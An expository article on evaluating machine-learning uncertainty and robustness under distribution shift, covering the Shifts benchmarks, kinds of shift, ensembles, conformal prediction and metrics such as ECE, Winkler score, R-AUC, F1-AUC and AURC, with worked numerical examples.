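# Benchmarks for uncertainty and robustness under distribution shift in large-scale industrial machine learning

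## Distribution shift and predictive uncertainty: the background

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it receives in deployment. Predictive uncertainty is the doubt about a single prediction. Many models can quantify it with an uncertainty score, which should be higher for predictions that are more likely to be wrong or to have larger errors. A benchmark is a public dataset with fixed test data and metrics, so that researchers can compare methods on the same task. Benchmarks for distribution shift contain in-domain data, which match the training distribution, and shifted data, which do not. Researchers use them to measure a model's robustness, meaning how little its predictions worsen on shifted data, and to check whether higher uncertainty scores correspond to more frequent or larger errors.

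Ordinary test sets measure neither robustness to distribution shift nor the quality of uncertainty estimates. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) introduced *Shifts*, a dataset of weather, translation and driving tasks from the technology company Yandex. Most machine learning assumes that training, validation and deployment data are independent draws from one distribution, but they write that this assumption seldom holds in real applications.

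### Why a random test split misleads

A weather service might train a temperature forecaster on station records from September to early April, then use it through the summer. The usual way to test such a model is to split the rows at random, train on 80% of them and test on the rest. Every test row then comes from the same period as the training rows, often from the same day, so the test error, however low, doesn't measure accuracy on summer days.

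Rows from the same day also leak information. *RainCheck* (2026), on rainfall forecasting in Bangladesh, reports that a random split puts about 80% of the other stations' records for the forecast day in the training set. A flexible model can learn that day's weather from them, even if its only inputs are station and date. Under this split, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with calendar inputs alone reached an AUC of 0.889, where AUC is the chance that a wet day gets a higher score than a dry one. No model exceeded 0.879 on a test set from later years, even with the previous week's rainfall among its inputs.

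The effect is far larger where records follow each other closely. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel flow of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from records taken once a second. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. With a random split, two methods built from decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, scored 0.99 and 0.98. When the team trained on the earliest 80% of the records and tested on the last 20%, these scores fell to −0.36 and −0.10, while ridge regression, a linear method, rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Choosing the model with the best random-split score would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worst on later records. Almost every test second in the random split had its neighbours in the training set,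 and the tree models had in effect memorised them. Repeating the random split ten times gave nearly the same scores each time, so the repeats did not reveal the problem. The results come from one ship, and the negative scores are for default settings. After tuning on time-ordered data, one XGBoost version reached 0.69 on a later test period.

Nor can one simply subtract a fixed discount from random-split scores. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained click predictors on a log of 40.4 million advertisement impressions and compared random with time-ordered testing. For one training window the random split raised AUC by about 0.014 over the nearest future day. With the window moved forward by a single day, the difference was under 0.001. (Part of the first gap may come from training size, since the random split had 20% more rows there.)

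The mistake is easy to make because such data often look like a plain table with no time axis. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), a case study on reducing false calls, describes one such dataset. A random split seems natural for it but gives unrealistic results because the data drift. The paper recommends checking for drift before modelling, or at least keeping the most recent records for the test set.

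### Three ways for data to shift

Let $x$ be the inputs, $y$ the target, $p$ the training distribution and $q$ the distribution in deployment. Distribution shift means that $p(x,y) \neq q(x,y)$. The joint distribution factors as either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the usual kinds of shift are distinguished by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution changes, $q(x) \neq p(x)$, but the conditional distribution of the target stays the same, $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. A ship that moves from a sheltered route to a rough one meets higher waves more often, but a given speed, draught and wave height still require the same engine power. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls covariate shift the natural assumption where the inputs cause the target, as they do in this example.

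In label shift, or prior probability shift, the class shares change, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, so $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. In the advertising log that Liu used, the share of impressions that ended in a click moved between 15.2% and 18.2% over the test days. This is label shift if the features of clicked and unclicked impressions stayed the same and only their shares changed. In that case, Bayes' rule corrects the model's predictions. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the correction, which reweights each predicted probability by the change in the class shares and therefore requires knowing the new click rate. Suppose a model was trained on data with an 18% click rate and gives an impression a 20% chance of a click. If the overall rate drops to 15%, the corrected chance is about 16.7%.

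Conditional shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$ beyond what a change in class proportions would explain. Many authors call it concept shift or concept drift. For example, marine growth roughens a ship's hull and raises its drag, so the ship burns more fuel at the same speed in the same sea than it did when the hull was clean. Unless the inputs include the hull's condition, they are the same as before. *Shift Happens* calls conditional shift hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between $x$ and $y$ has changed in an unknown way. It is also the hardest kind of shift to notice, because an uncertainty score is normally computed from the input and the trained model. If $q(x) = p(x)$, the scores are therefore distributed exactly as before, however large the errors have become.

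Real datasets rarely show only one kind of distribution shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) puts the other combinations in a residual class, which probably includes the shift a weather forecasting model faces when it is trained on mild winter data and applied to a polar summer.

A benchmark's builders can also create the shift themselves by corrupting clean test data, for instance by blurring images or scrambling some columns of a table. They then know what changed and by how much, and can raise the severity in steps, but the data are less realistic. *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, a post by the Oxford research group OATML, objects that corruptions such as Gaussian blur yield images far from those a deployed model might encounter. Shift found in collected data avoids that objection, but the builders cannot control what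 changes. When a driving dataset moves from one city to another, road layout, traffic law and driving habits all change at once, so a rise in error cannot be attributed to any one of them.

### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

Predictions are uncertain for two reasons. Data uncertainty, which most papers call aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, when a car reaches a T-junction without indicating, no number of similar recordings would settle which way it will turn. Distribution shift mainly affects knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. A motion predictor that learned on dry streets, for instance, has little relevant data for predicting motion in snow. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, illustrate the difference with a thought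 experiment in which the learner is given the true distribution $p(y \mid x)$ and only data uncertainty remains.

### From a model's output to an uncertainty score

A single model can provide its own uncertainty score. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the score can be one minus the largest probability or the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. For a numerical target, the model can output a mean and a variance, and the variance is the score. These scores add almost no computation, but they describe the noise the model learned from its training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the model may well give a small variance and be far off.

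**Deep ensembles.** Here one trains the same network several times from different random starts and averages the predictions. If member $m$ predicts mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first term estimates data uncertainty, and the second (the disagreement) estimates knowledge uncertainty. Suppose three temperature models each predict a variance of 4. If all three predict 10°C, the total variance is 4. If they predict 6, 10 and 14°C, the average is still 10°C, but the total variance is about 14.7.

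Classification works the same way, using entropy. If two ensemble members each give rain and sun a 50% probability, their average prediction is 50/50. The average is also 50/50 if one member is certain of rain and the other is certain of sun. The entropy of the average is one bit in both cases. Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves zero bits in the first case and one bit in the second. This difference, the mutual information, measures knowledge uncertainty.

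Averaging tends to improve the predictions too. Malinin and colleagues explain that each member picks up different spurious correlations, which partly cancel out. The method also works for models other than neural networks, and their weather baseline is an ensemble of ten tree-based models with different random seeds. The drawback is that ten models take about ten times as much compute to train and run as one.

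Whether disagreement among ensemble members is worth the extra computation depends on the use. Hofman and colleagues found that on ImageNet photographs, a single model was highly competitive at identifying its own likely errors, but a deep ensemble was clearly better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of image. Malinin and colleagues found a related split within their weather ensembles, where scores of knowledge uncertainty were better at telling shifted inputs from in-domain ones and scores of total uncertainty were better at finding errors.

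**Monte Carlo dropout** makes an ensemble from a single network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network's units at each training step and is normally turned off after training. If it is left on, the same input gives a slightly different answer on every run, and several runs can serve as the ensemble's members. For their brain-scan task in *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) trained networks with half the units dropped and combined five runs of each. This method avoids training several networks, but the one network must still be run several times. Because the members share one set of weights, they are less independent than separately trained networks.

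Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's probabilities after training. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class, then turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_k}$. Temperature scaling first divides every $z_k$ by one number $T$, chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out data as well as possible. For example, if two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% without scaling and 73% with $T = 2$. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. The method improves calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, at least on data like the held-out set, but the correction can fail under distribution shift.

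**Conformal prediction.** The output here is an interval, or a set of classes, that should contain the true value with a chosen probability $1-\alpha$. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) sets out the common "split" version, which for a temperature forecaster with a target of 90% runs as follows:

1. Set aside records that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. Compute a score for each that says how badly the prediction fits the truth. The absolute error will do.
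3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, here the 90th of 99. Suppose it is 3.1°C.
4. For a new input, give the prediction ± 3.1°C.

Any model can be used, though a bad one gives wide intervals. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the held-out records and the new one does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the errors, so with probability at least 90% it is among the 90 smallest. That 90% is an average over inputs, and coverage for one kind of weather may be much lower. If the score is the absolute error, every interval has the same width, so the widths cannot rank predictions by uncertainty. Dividing each error by the spread that the model predicted for it gives widths that vary.

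Winter records and a summer day are not exchangeable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, name drift over time as a common way for deployed models to break the condition, and reduce the damage by weighting the held-out records. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a sense of the possible loss, for a variant that scores each record with a model fitted to the earlier ones. Coverage, the share of true values inside the intervals, is at least

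$$1 - 2\alpha - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(P_i, P_{n+1}),$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and an average distance of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum drops from 90% to 70%. Actual coverage may be much better. But in use nobody knows the distance, which is why one needs test data that have really shifted.

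### Why robustness and uncertainty belong in one test

Researchers long evaluated robustness and uncertainty separately. They tested robustness by comparing errors on in-domain and shifted data, and tested uncertainty estimates by checking whether the scores could be used to distinguish shifted data from in-domain data.

The argument for testing robustness and uncertainty together is that no model can be robust to every shift. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin and colleagues base this claim on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best on every possible problem. But deployed models do not face every possible problem. The 2021 paper's practical argument seems stronger, that conditions vary too much for anyone to collect data on all of them. Models will therefore sometimes fail, and a high uncertainty score in those cases lets a person take over or a car slow down.

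*Correction: the sentence on the practical version of the argument should read "The practical version of the argument, from the 2021 paper, is stronger: conditions vary too much for anyone to collect data on all of them."*

Separating in-domain data from shifted data is also a poor test of an uncertainty score, as two driving examples from OATML show. A model trained in Moscow predicts badly on a Moscow street with extremely dense traffic, which is rare in its training data. Its uncertainty score should be high, even though the scene counts as in-domain. The same model predicts well on a quiet Tel Aviv street that resembles many in Moscow, so the score should be low even though the scene counts as shifted. A test that rewards high scores on all Tel Aviv scenes and low scores on all Moscow scenes would penalize the correct score in both cases. The Shifts tasks therefore pool in-domain and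 shifted data, and their main metrics depend on whether uncertainty follows the error of each prediction.

### Canonical partitions

A canonical partition is a fixed division of a dataset into training, development and evaluation parts that all users of a benchmark share so that their results are comparable. Teams fit models on the training part, compare and adjust them on the development part, and report results on the evaluation part. In the Shifts datasets, the development and evaluation parts each have an in-domain half and a shifted half.

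Malinin and colleagues split the weather data by date and climate. The training and in-domain data run from September 2018 to 8 April 2019 and cover tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. The shifted development data come from snow climates between 8 July and 1 September 2019. The shifted evaluation data come from snow and polar climates between 14 May and 8 July. This period is seasonally further from the training months than the development period is, since late August borders on September.

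The shifted development and evaluation sets differ on purpose. Benchmark users are not supposed to know in advance how the data will shift, just as they would not know in deployment. But a team that tries fifty models on the shifted development data and keeps the best has partly tuned its choice to that shift. If the evaluation data had shifted in the same way, its final score would partly reflect that tuning. For this reason, entrants in the 2021 competition on these datasets received new data for its last two weeks, some of which matched neither the training data nor the development data.

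## How accuracy, calibration and uncertainty ranking are scored

Accuracy scores compare predictions with the true values, without using the stated uncertainty. For classification, the simplest is the error rate, the share of predictions that are wrong. For numerical targets, the usual scores are the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean squared error (MSE) and its square root (RMSE), which is in the same units as the target. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 0, 1, 2 and 3°C have an MAE of 1.5°C but an RMSE of about 1.9°C.

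The error rate hides failures on rare classes. If 95% of days are dry, a model that always predicts a dry day is wrong only 5% of the time. F1 is a stricter score, computed for each class as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's true cases that the model finds. The always-dry model has an F1 of 0.97 for dry days and 0 for wet ones, so its macro-averaged F1, the plain average over the classes, is 0.49.

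The error measure has to suit the task, so translations are scored by their overlap with a reference translation, vehicle paths by their distance from the true path, and lesion outlines by a normalised form of the Dice overlap score. But even a well-suited accuracy score doesn't help a user decide which predictions to distrust.

### Scores for stated probabilities

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from calibration, as the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the definition for two classes, with $Z$ the stated probability of the positive class and $Y$ the true label, 0 or 1:

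$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z\,\big|\,\big].$$

With more classes, researchers usually take $Z$ to be the largest class probability (the model's confidence) and set $Y = 1$ when the prediction is right. A model rarely states exactly the same probability many times, so in practice they sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compute

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

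where acc is the share of right predictions in a bin and conf is their average confidence.

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80% of a test set, but one always outputs a confidence of 0.80 and the other always outputs 0.99. Each classifier's predictions all fall into one bin, so their expected calibration errors (ECE) are $|0.80 - 0.80| = 0$ and $|0.80 - 0.99| = 0.19$. The second classifier's overconfidence affects its ECE but not its accuracy. The first classifier has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong predictions, so nobody could use it to choose which predictions to check.

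The **Brier score** is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome. **Negative log-likelihood** (NLL) is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_i(y_i).$$

Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, which means a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probability. If an event has probability $q$, the expected Brier score for predicting $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$.

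Now add a third classifier, which states 0.95 for half of its predictions and 0.65 for the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Its accuracy is also 80%. With "the prediction is right" as the event, the three compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 or 0.65 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.42 |

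The third classifier is no better calibrated than the first, but it separates safer predictions from riskier ones, and its Brier score and NLL are both better. Overconfidence raises the second classifier's Brier score by 0.036, the square of its calibration gap, and nearly doubles its NLL. A wrong prediction made with 0.99 confidence has an NLL of 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a right one.

NLL can therefore depend heavily on a few records. It becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to the true class of even one record. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on deciding when to trust an image classifier, clips probabilities at $10^{-15}$, which limits the loss on one prediction to about 34.5. On a test set of 1,000 records, one prediction at that limit still adds about 0.035 to the average. The Brier score is bounded, but two versions are in use. The multiclass version sums the squared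 differences over all classes, which for two classes gives twice the value of the formula above.

Both scores also mix calibration with ranking. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a problem when the aim is to find errors. They add that the two scores work only for confidences that come straight from the classifier's output. For example, one cannot compute a Brier score for the disagreement among ensemble members.

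Calibration on shifted data should be reported separately, because pooling it with in-domain data can hide miscalibration completely. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 90% of in-domain records and 70% of shifted ones. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the pooled ECE is 0, although the model is underconfident on in-domain data and overconfident on shifted data.

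### How binning distorts calibration error

Binned ECE has both an upward and a downward bias. The downward bias arises when underconfident and overconfident predictions share a bin and their errors cancel. Suppose a model assigns 0.72 confidence to 100 predictions, of which 78 are right, and 0.78 to another 100, of which 72 are right. Each group is off by 0.06. With ten equal bins, both groups fall between 0.7 and 0.8, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the binned error is zero. With twenty bins, the groups separate and the binned error is 0.06. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* warns of this cancellation, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) states more generally that a fixed binning scheme gives a lower bound on the calibration error.

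Sampling noise pushes the binned ECE estimate up. If a perfectly calibrated model states 0.80 for 25 predictions, it will seldom be right on exactly 20 of them, and the expected gap in that bin is about 0.06. With 2,500 predictions it is about 0.006. As *V-ECE* (2026) points out, the estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. In benchmarks whose shifted part is smaller than the in-domain part, noise alone will tend to give the shifted part a larger ECE.

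Using more bins reduces cancellation but adds noise. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses a squared version of the error and finds that the noise bias fades with more data if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of records. However, the binned error is still a weaker measure than the true calibration error, and no estimator is guaranteed to converge to the true error without further assumptions.

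With equal-width bins, some bins may also hold almost no records. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025), a statistics paper that uses ECE to check a classifier, discusses this problem and notes that other binning strategies also work poorly when most outputs lie very close to 0 or 1, because the bin edges then nearly coincide.

Researchers have proposed several fixes for expected calibration error (ECE). *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, a method by Roelofs and colleagues that adds bins as long as accuracy still increases from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* replaces the plug-in gap with a measure of how much a recalibration function, which maps each stated probability to a corrected one, improves the predictions' score on held-out data. A badly fitted function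 can only lower this estimate, so noise no longer makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated, but the method may understate real miscalibration. Even with these fixes, ECE values from different papers are comparable only if the binning matches.

### Scores for prediction intervals

For intervals $[l_i, u_i]$, **coverage** is the share of true values that fall inside:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}.$$

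Prediction intervals with a nominal level of 95% should contain the true value 95% of the time. Higher coverage is not better, because any method can reach 100% with wide enough intervals. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports a method that reached 100% with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the target variable.

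**Normalised width** reveals this. It is the average interval width divided by a scale $S$ of the target, commonly its range:

$$\text{normalised width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{u_i - l_i}{S}.$$

Dividing by a scale $S$ makes interval widths comparable across units such as kilowatts and degrees. Intervals of zero width get the best score, so the score is meaningful only alongside coverage. If the shifted data span a wider range of targets and $S$ is that range, intervals of unchanged width will seem to have narrowed. Using the training range for both shifted and unshifted data avoids this.

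The **Winkler score** combines the two. For a nominal level of $1-\alpha$, it is the width plus a penalty for each unit by which the interval misses:

$$W = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, l - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y - u).$$

For a 95% interval, $\alpha = 0.05$ and the penalty is 40 per unit. If the true value is 13, the interval from 10 to 12 is 2 wide and misses by 1, so it scores $2 + 40 = 42$. The interval from 5 to 20 contains the value and scores its width, 15. Lower is better, so the wide interval scores better. The narrow one would have scored better for any true value inside it, or above it up to about 12.3.

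The factor $2/\alpha$ is chosen so that the interval with the best expected score leaves out probability $\alpha/2$ on each side. For a 95% interval, the factor is 40. Raising the upper end by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the width and reduces the penalty by $40\delta$ whenever the true value lies above the interval. On average, these two effects balance when the true value lies above the interval with probability 1/40, or 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

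The steep penalty makes the average sensitive to a few bad misses. If 99 intervals score 5 each and one misses by 50 units, that one miss adds about 20 to the mean. The score is in the units of the target, and it doesn't distinguish intervals that are too wide from intervals that are in the wrong place.

**Worst-subgroup coverage** addresses a weakness of coverage itself, which is an average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of test records come from ordinary operation, where the intervals cover 98.5% of true values, and 10% come from heavy seas, where they cover 63.5%. Overall coverage is exactly 95%. Lawal and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into groups $g$ and report the lowest coverage among them:

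$$\min_g \Pr(Y \in \hat{C}(X) \mid G = g).$$

The lowest coverage in any group is treated as a practical stand-in for correct coverage at every input, which no method can guarantee from finite data. The result depends on who defines the groups and how finely they divide the data. It is also biased downwards when groups are small, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to fall below the true value. With ten groups of 20 records each and a true coverage of 95% in all of them, the chance is better than even that at least one group shows 85% or less.

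Abstention complicates each of these scores. Some conformal methods abstain by returning an infinite interval when their held-out data cannot support a finite one. An infinite interval contains every value, so counting it would let a method raise its coverage by answering less often, and would make its average width infinite. Lawal and colleagues compute coverage only over the inputs that a method answers, and report it with the abstention rate and the number of answers. Without the last two figures, a method that answers 15 of 100 inputs and covers 14 of them would show 93% coverage, even though only 14 of the 100 inputs received a correct finite interval.

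### Error-retention curves and R-AUC

Calibration and coverage do not apply to every uncertainty score. Ensemble disagreement, for example, is neither a probability nor an interval, but it can be judged by how well it ranks predictions by error. Ranking matters when a person has time to check only 5% of the predictions and wants to check the worst 5%.

Malinin and colleagues build their main metric on this picture of a model that can consult an expert. Sort the predictions by uncertainty. Replace the most uncertain ones with the true values, as if the expert had supplied them, and compute the mean error over the whole dataset, with zero error for every replacement. With $e_{(i)}$ the error of the $i$-th most certain of $N$ predictions, the mean error when the model keeps $k$ of them is

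$$E(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}.$$

The plot of $E(k)$ against the retained share $k/N$ is the error-retention curve, and **R-AUC** is the area under it. Lower is better.

For example, four predictions might have squared errors of 0, 1, 4 and 9. One model ranks them perfectly, assigning higher uncertainty to larger errors, while another ranks them in reverse order.

| Retained share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
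|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Mean error, reversed ranking | 0 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

By the trapezoid rule, the first area is $0.25 \times (0 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 3.5/2) \approx 0.81$ and the second is about 2.69. Both models have a mean error of 3.5, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

R-AUC falls when either the ranking or the predictions improve, so the number alone doesn't show which has changed. If the second model halves all its errors, its squared errors drop to a quarter of their previous size and its R-AUC drops to 0.67. It then beats the first model, even though it still ranks its errors as badly as possible. Malinin and colleagues would accept this result because they give robustness and uncertainty equal importance, but a team that wants to know whether its new uncertainty score is good needs more than R-AUC.

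What it can do is compare the curve with two reference curves for the same predictions, both of which Malinin and colleagues plot. A random ranking gives on average a straight line from zero to the mean error, with an area of half the mean error (1.75 in the example). The optimal ranking sorts by the true errors. The ratio

$$\frac{A_{\text{random}} - A}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{optimal}}}$$

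is then 1 for the perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reversed ranking, whatever the accuracy. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports a rescaling of this kind, which it credits to Vazhentsev and colleagues, for a closely related area. The reason it gives is that raw values depend on the dataset and the model and are hard to interpret alone.

For regression, uncertainty estimates usually cannot achieve the optimal curve. If every error is an independent draw from the same noise distribution, for example, the correct uncertainty is the same for every prediction, so ranking by it is no better than ranking at random. The ratio is then about 0, even though the uncertainty estimates could not be improved. The ratio is most reliable for comparing uncertainty scores on the same predictions.

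### The F1-retention curve

Malinin and colleagues name two weaknesses of R-AUC and add a second curve because of them.

The first weakness appears when errors are of similar size. If the four squared errors were 3, 3, 4 and 4, the mean would still be 3.5, but the perfect ranking would have an area of 1.63 and the reversed one 1.88, compared with 0.81 and 2.69 before. Ranking would hardly matter, and R-AUC would mostly follow accuracy. The second weakness appears in regression at low retention. Once the expert has replaced the predictions that have large systematic errors, most of the remaining error is noise in the targets, such as a thermometer's measurement error, and no uncertainty score can predict which reading will be off.

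Their remedy is to replace the size of an error with a yes-or-no question. A prediction is *acceptable* if its error is at most a fixed threshold $T_e$ that depends on the task. A temperature forecast within one degree of the truth might count as acceptable. The uncertainty score then acts as a classifier that marks the $k$ most certain predictions as acceptable and the rest as unacceptable, and F1 measures how well it does. Let $A$ be the number of truly acceptable predictions and $T_k$ the number of those among the $k$ retained. Precision is $T_k/k$, recall is $T_k/A$, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

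$$\text{F1}(k) = \frac{2\,T_k}{k + A}.$$

The F1-retention curve plots this against the retained share, and **F1-AUC** is the area under it. Here, higher is better.

In the first example the absolute errors are 0, 1, 2 and 3 degrees, so two predictions are acceptable with a threshold of one degree. Under the perfect ranking, F1 is 0.67, 1, 0.8 and 0.67 as the model keeps one, two, three and four predictions. Under the reversed ranking it is 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.67. The areas under the two curves are 0.70 and 0.18. Both curves end at the same point because F1 depends only on the number of acceptable predictions when the model keeps all of them. For the squared errors of 3, 3, 4 and 4, a threshold of 1.8 degrees also makes two predictions acceptable and gives the same two areas, so the two rankings now score very differently even though they had almost the same R-AUC.

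F1-AUC does not measure how far an error exceeds the threshold, so with a threshold of one degree, an error of 1.1 degrees counts the same as an error of 15. This makes it a poor choice when rare, huge errors are the main danger; R-AUC on squared errors is a good choice in that case. Changing the threshold may also change which of two models ranks higher.

Traub and colleagues found a deeper fault, which is that F1-AUC can get worse as a model gets better. Let $a$ be the share of acceptable predictions, and suppose the ranking is perfect. Up to a retained share of $a$, everything retained is acceptable and F1 at share $c$ is $2c/(a+c)$. Beyond that point no acceptable predictions remain to add, and F1 is $2a/(a+c)$. Integrating both pieces gives

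$$\text{F1-AUC}_{\text{optimal}} = 2a\left[1 + \ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{a}\right)\right)\right].$$

This rises to about 0.71 at $a \approx 0.56$, then falls to 0.68 at $a = 0.8$ and 0.61 at $a = 1$. A model whose predictions are all acceptable thus scores lower than a model that fails on half of its predictions but ranks them perfectly. This happens because the score averages over every rejection rate up to 100%, and when all predictions are acceptable, any rejection discards good ones and lowers recall.

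This fault appears only where the ranking is fairly good. With a random ranking, the area keeps rising with $a$, from 0.45 at $a = 0.5$ to 0.61 at $a = 1$. Some of the Shifts data lie in the affected range of $a$. On the driving task, the best baseline has an F1 of 89.7% at 95% retention, which is arithmetically possible only if at least 77% of its predictions were acceptable. A small drop in F1-AUC on such data does not necessarily mean that anything got worse.

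**F1 at 95% retention** is one point on the same curve. Malinin and colleagues chose it because they wanted a system that rejects no more than 5% of its inputs, which is closer to how a service would run than an average over all rejection rates. The same formula makes this score largely a measure of accuracy. If 60% of a model's predictions are acceptable, a perfect ranking gives an F1 of 0.77 at this point, a random one 0.74 and the worst possible one 0.71. A model with 70% acceptable predictions and a random ranking gets 0.81. Comparing two models' scores therefore reveals little about their uncertainty estimates unless the models are about equally accurate.

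### ROC-AUC for shift detection

For shift detection, the true targets play no part. One labels each test input as in-domain or shifted and asks how well the uncertainty score $U$ separates the two groups:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Pr(U_{\text{shifted}} > U_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(U_{\text{shifted}} = U_{\text{in}}).$$

If three in-domain inputs have uncertainties of 1, 2 and 5 and three shifted inputs have 3, 4 and 6, the shifted input has the higher uncertainty in seven of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 78%. Random scores would give 50% on average. The ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare uncertainty measures with different units.

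The ROC-AUC does not take prediction errors into account, so it can fall when a model improves. If new training makes a model accurate on the shifted inputs, its uncertainty on them should fall to the in-domain level, and the ROC-AUC would then drop towards 50%. OATML's quiet Tel Aviv street is one example.

ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how common shifted inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are shifted, a threshold that catches 90% of the shifted inputs and raises false alarms on 10% of the in-domain ones produces 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Some researchers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does reflect this imbalance.

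ROC-AUC can also measure how well uncertainty identifies errors. *ShiftGuard*, for example, treats wrong predictions as the positive class, so the value is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. This error-detection ROC-AUC measures only ranking, so a model that is nearly always wrong can still score high.

### The dispute over the risk-coverage curve

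Most work on abstention in classification uses a close relative of the retention curve. The model answers the inputs it is most confident about and rejects the rest. The curve shows the error among the answered inputs, called selective risk, against the share answered. This literature calls that share "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of intervals. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk for any loss as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by the share accepted. On a test set, and with errors sorted as before, the area under this curve (AURC) is

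$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}\right).$$

AURC differs from the retention curve only in dividing the inner sum by $k$ instead of $N$. Traub and colleagues argue that this makes AURC a flawed score. When $k$ is small, a single mistake makes up a large part of the risk, and it also counts in every later term. Out of 100 predictions, a mistake in the most confident one adds 0.052 to AURC, while a mistake in the 50th adds 0.007, about a seventh as much. If the divisor is $N$, a mistake in the most confident prediction counts only about twice as much as one in the 50th.

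As a result, a system with lower accuracy and worse ranking can still get a better AURC. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues compared a confidence score from a network trained to abstain on some inputs with an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout. The first system had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the second had the better AURC. Four very confident mistakes, out of the first system's 446, produced the early peaks in its curve. The photographs behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may amplify label noise.

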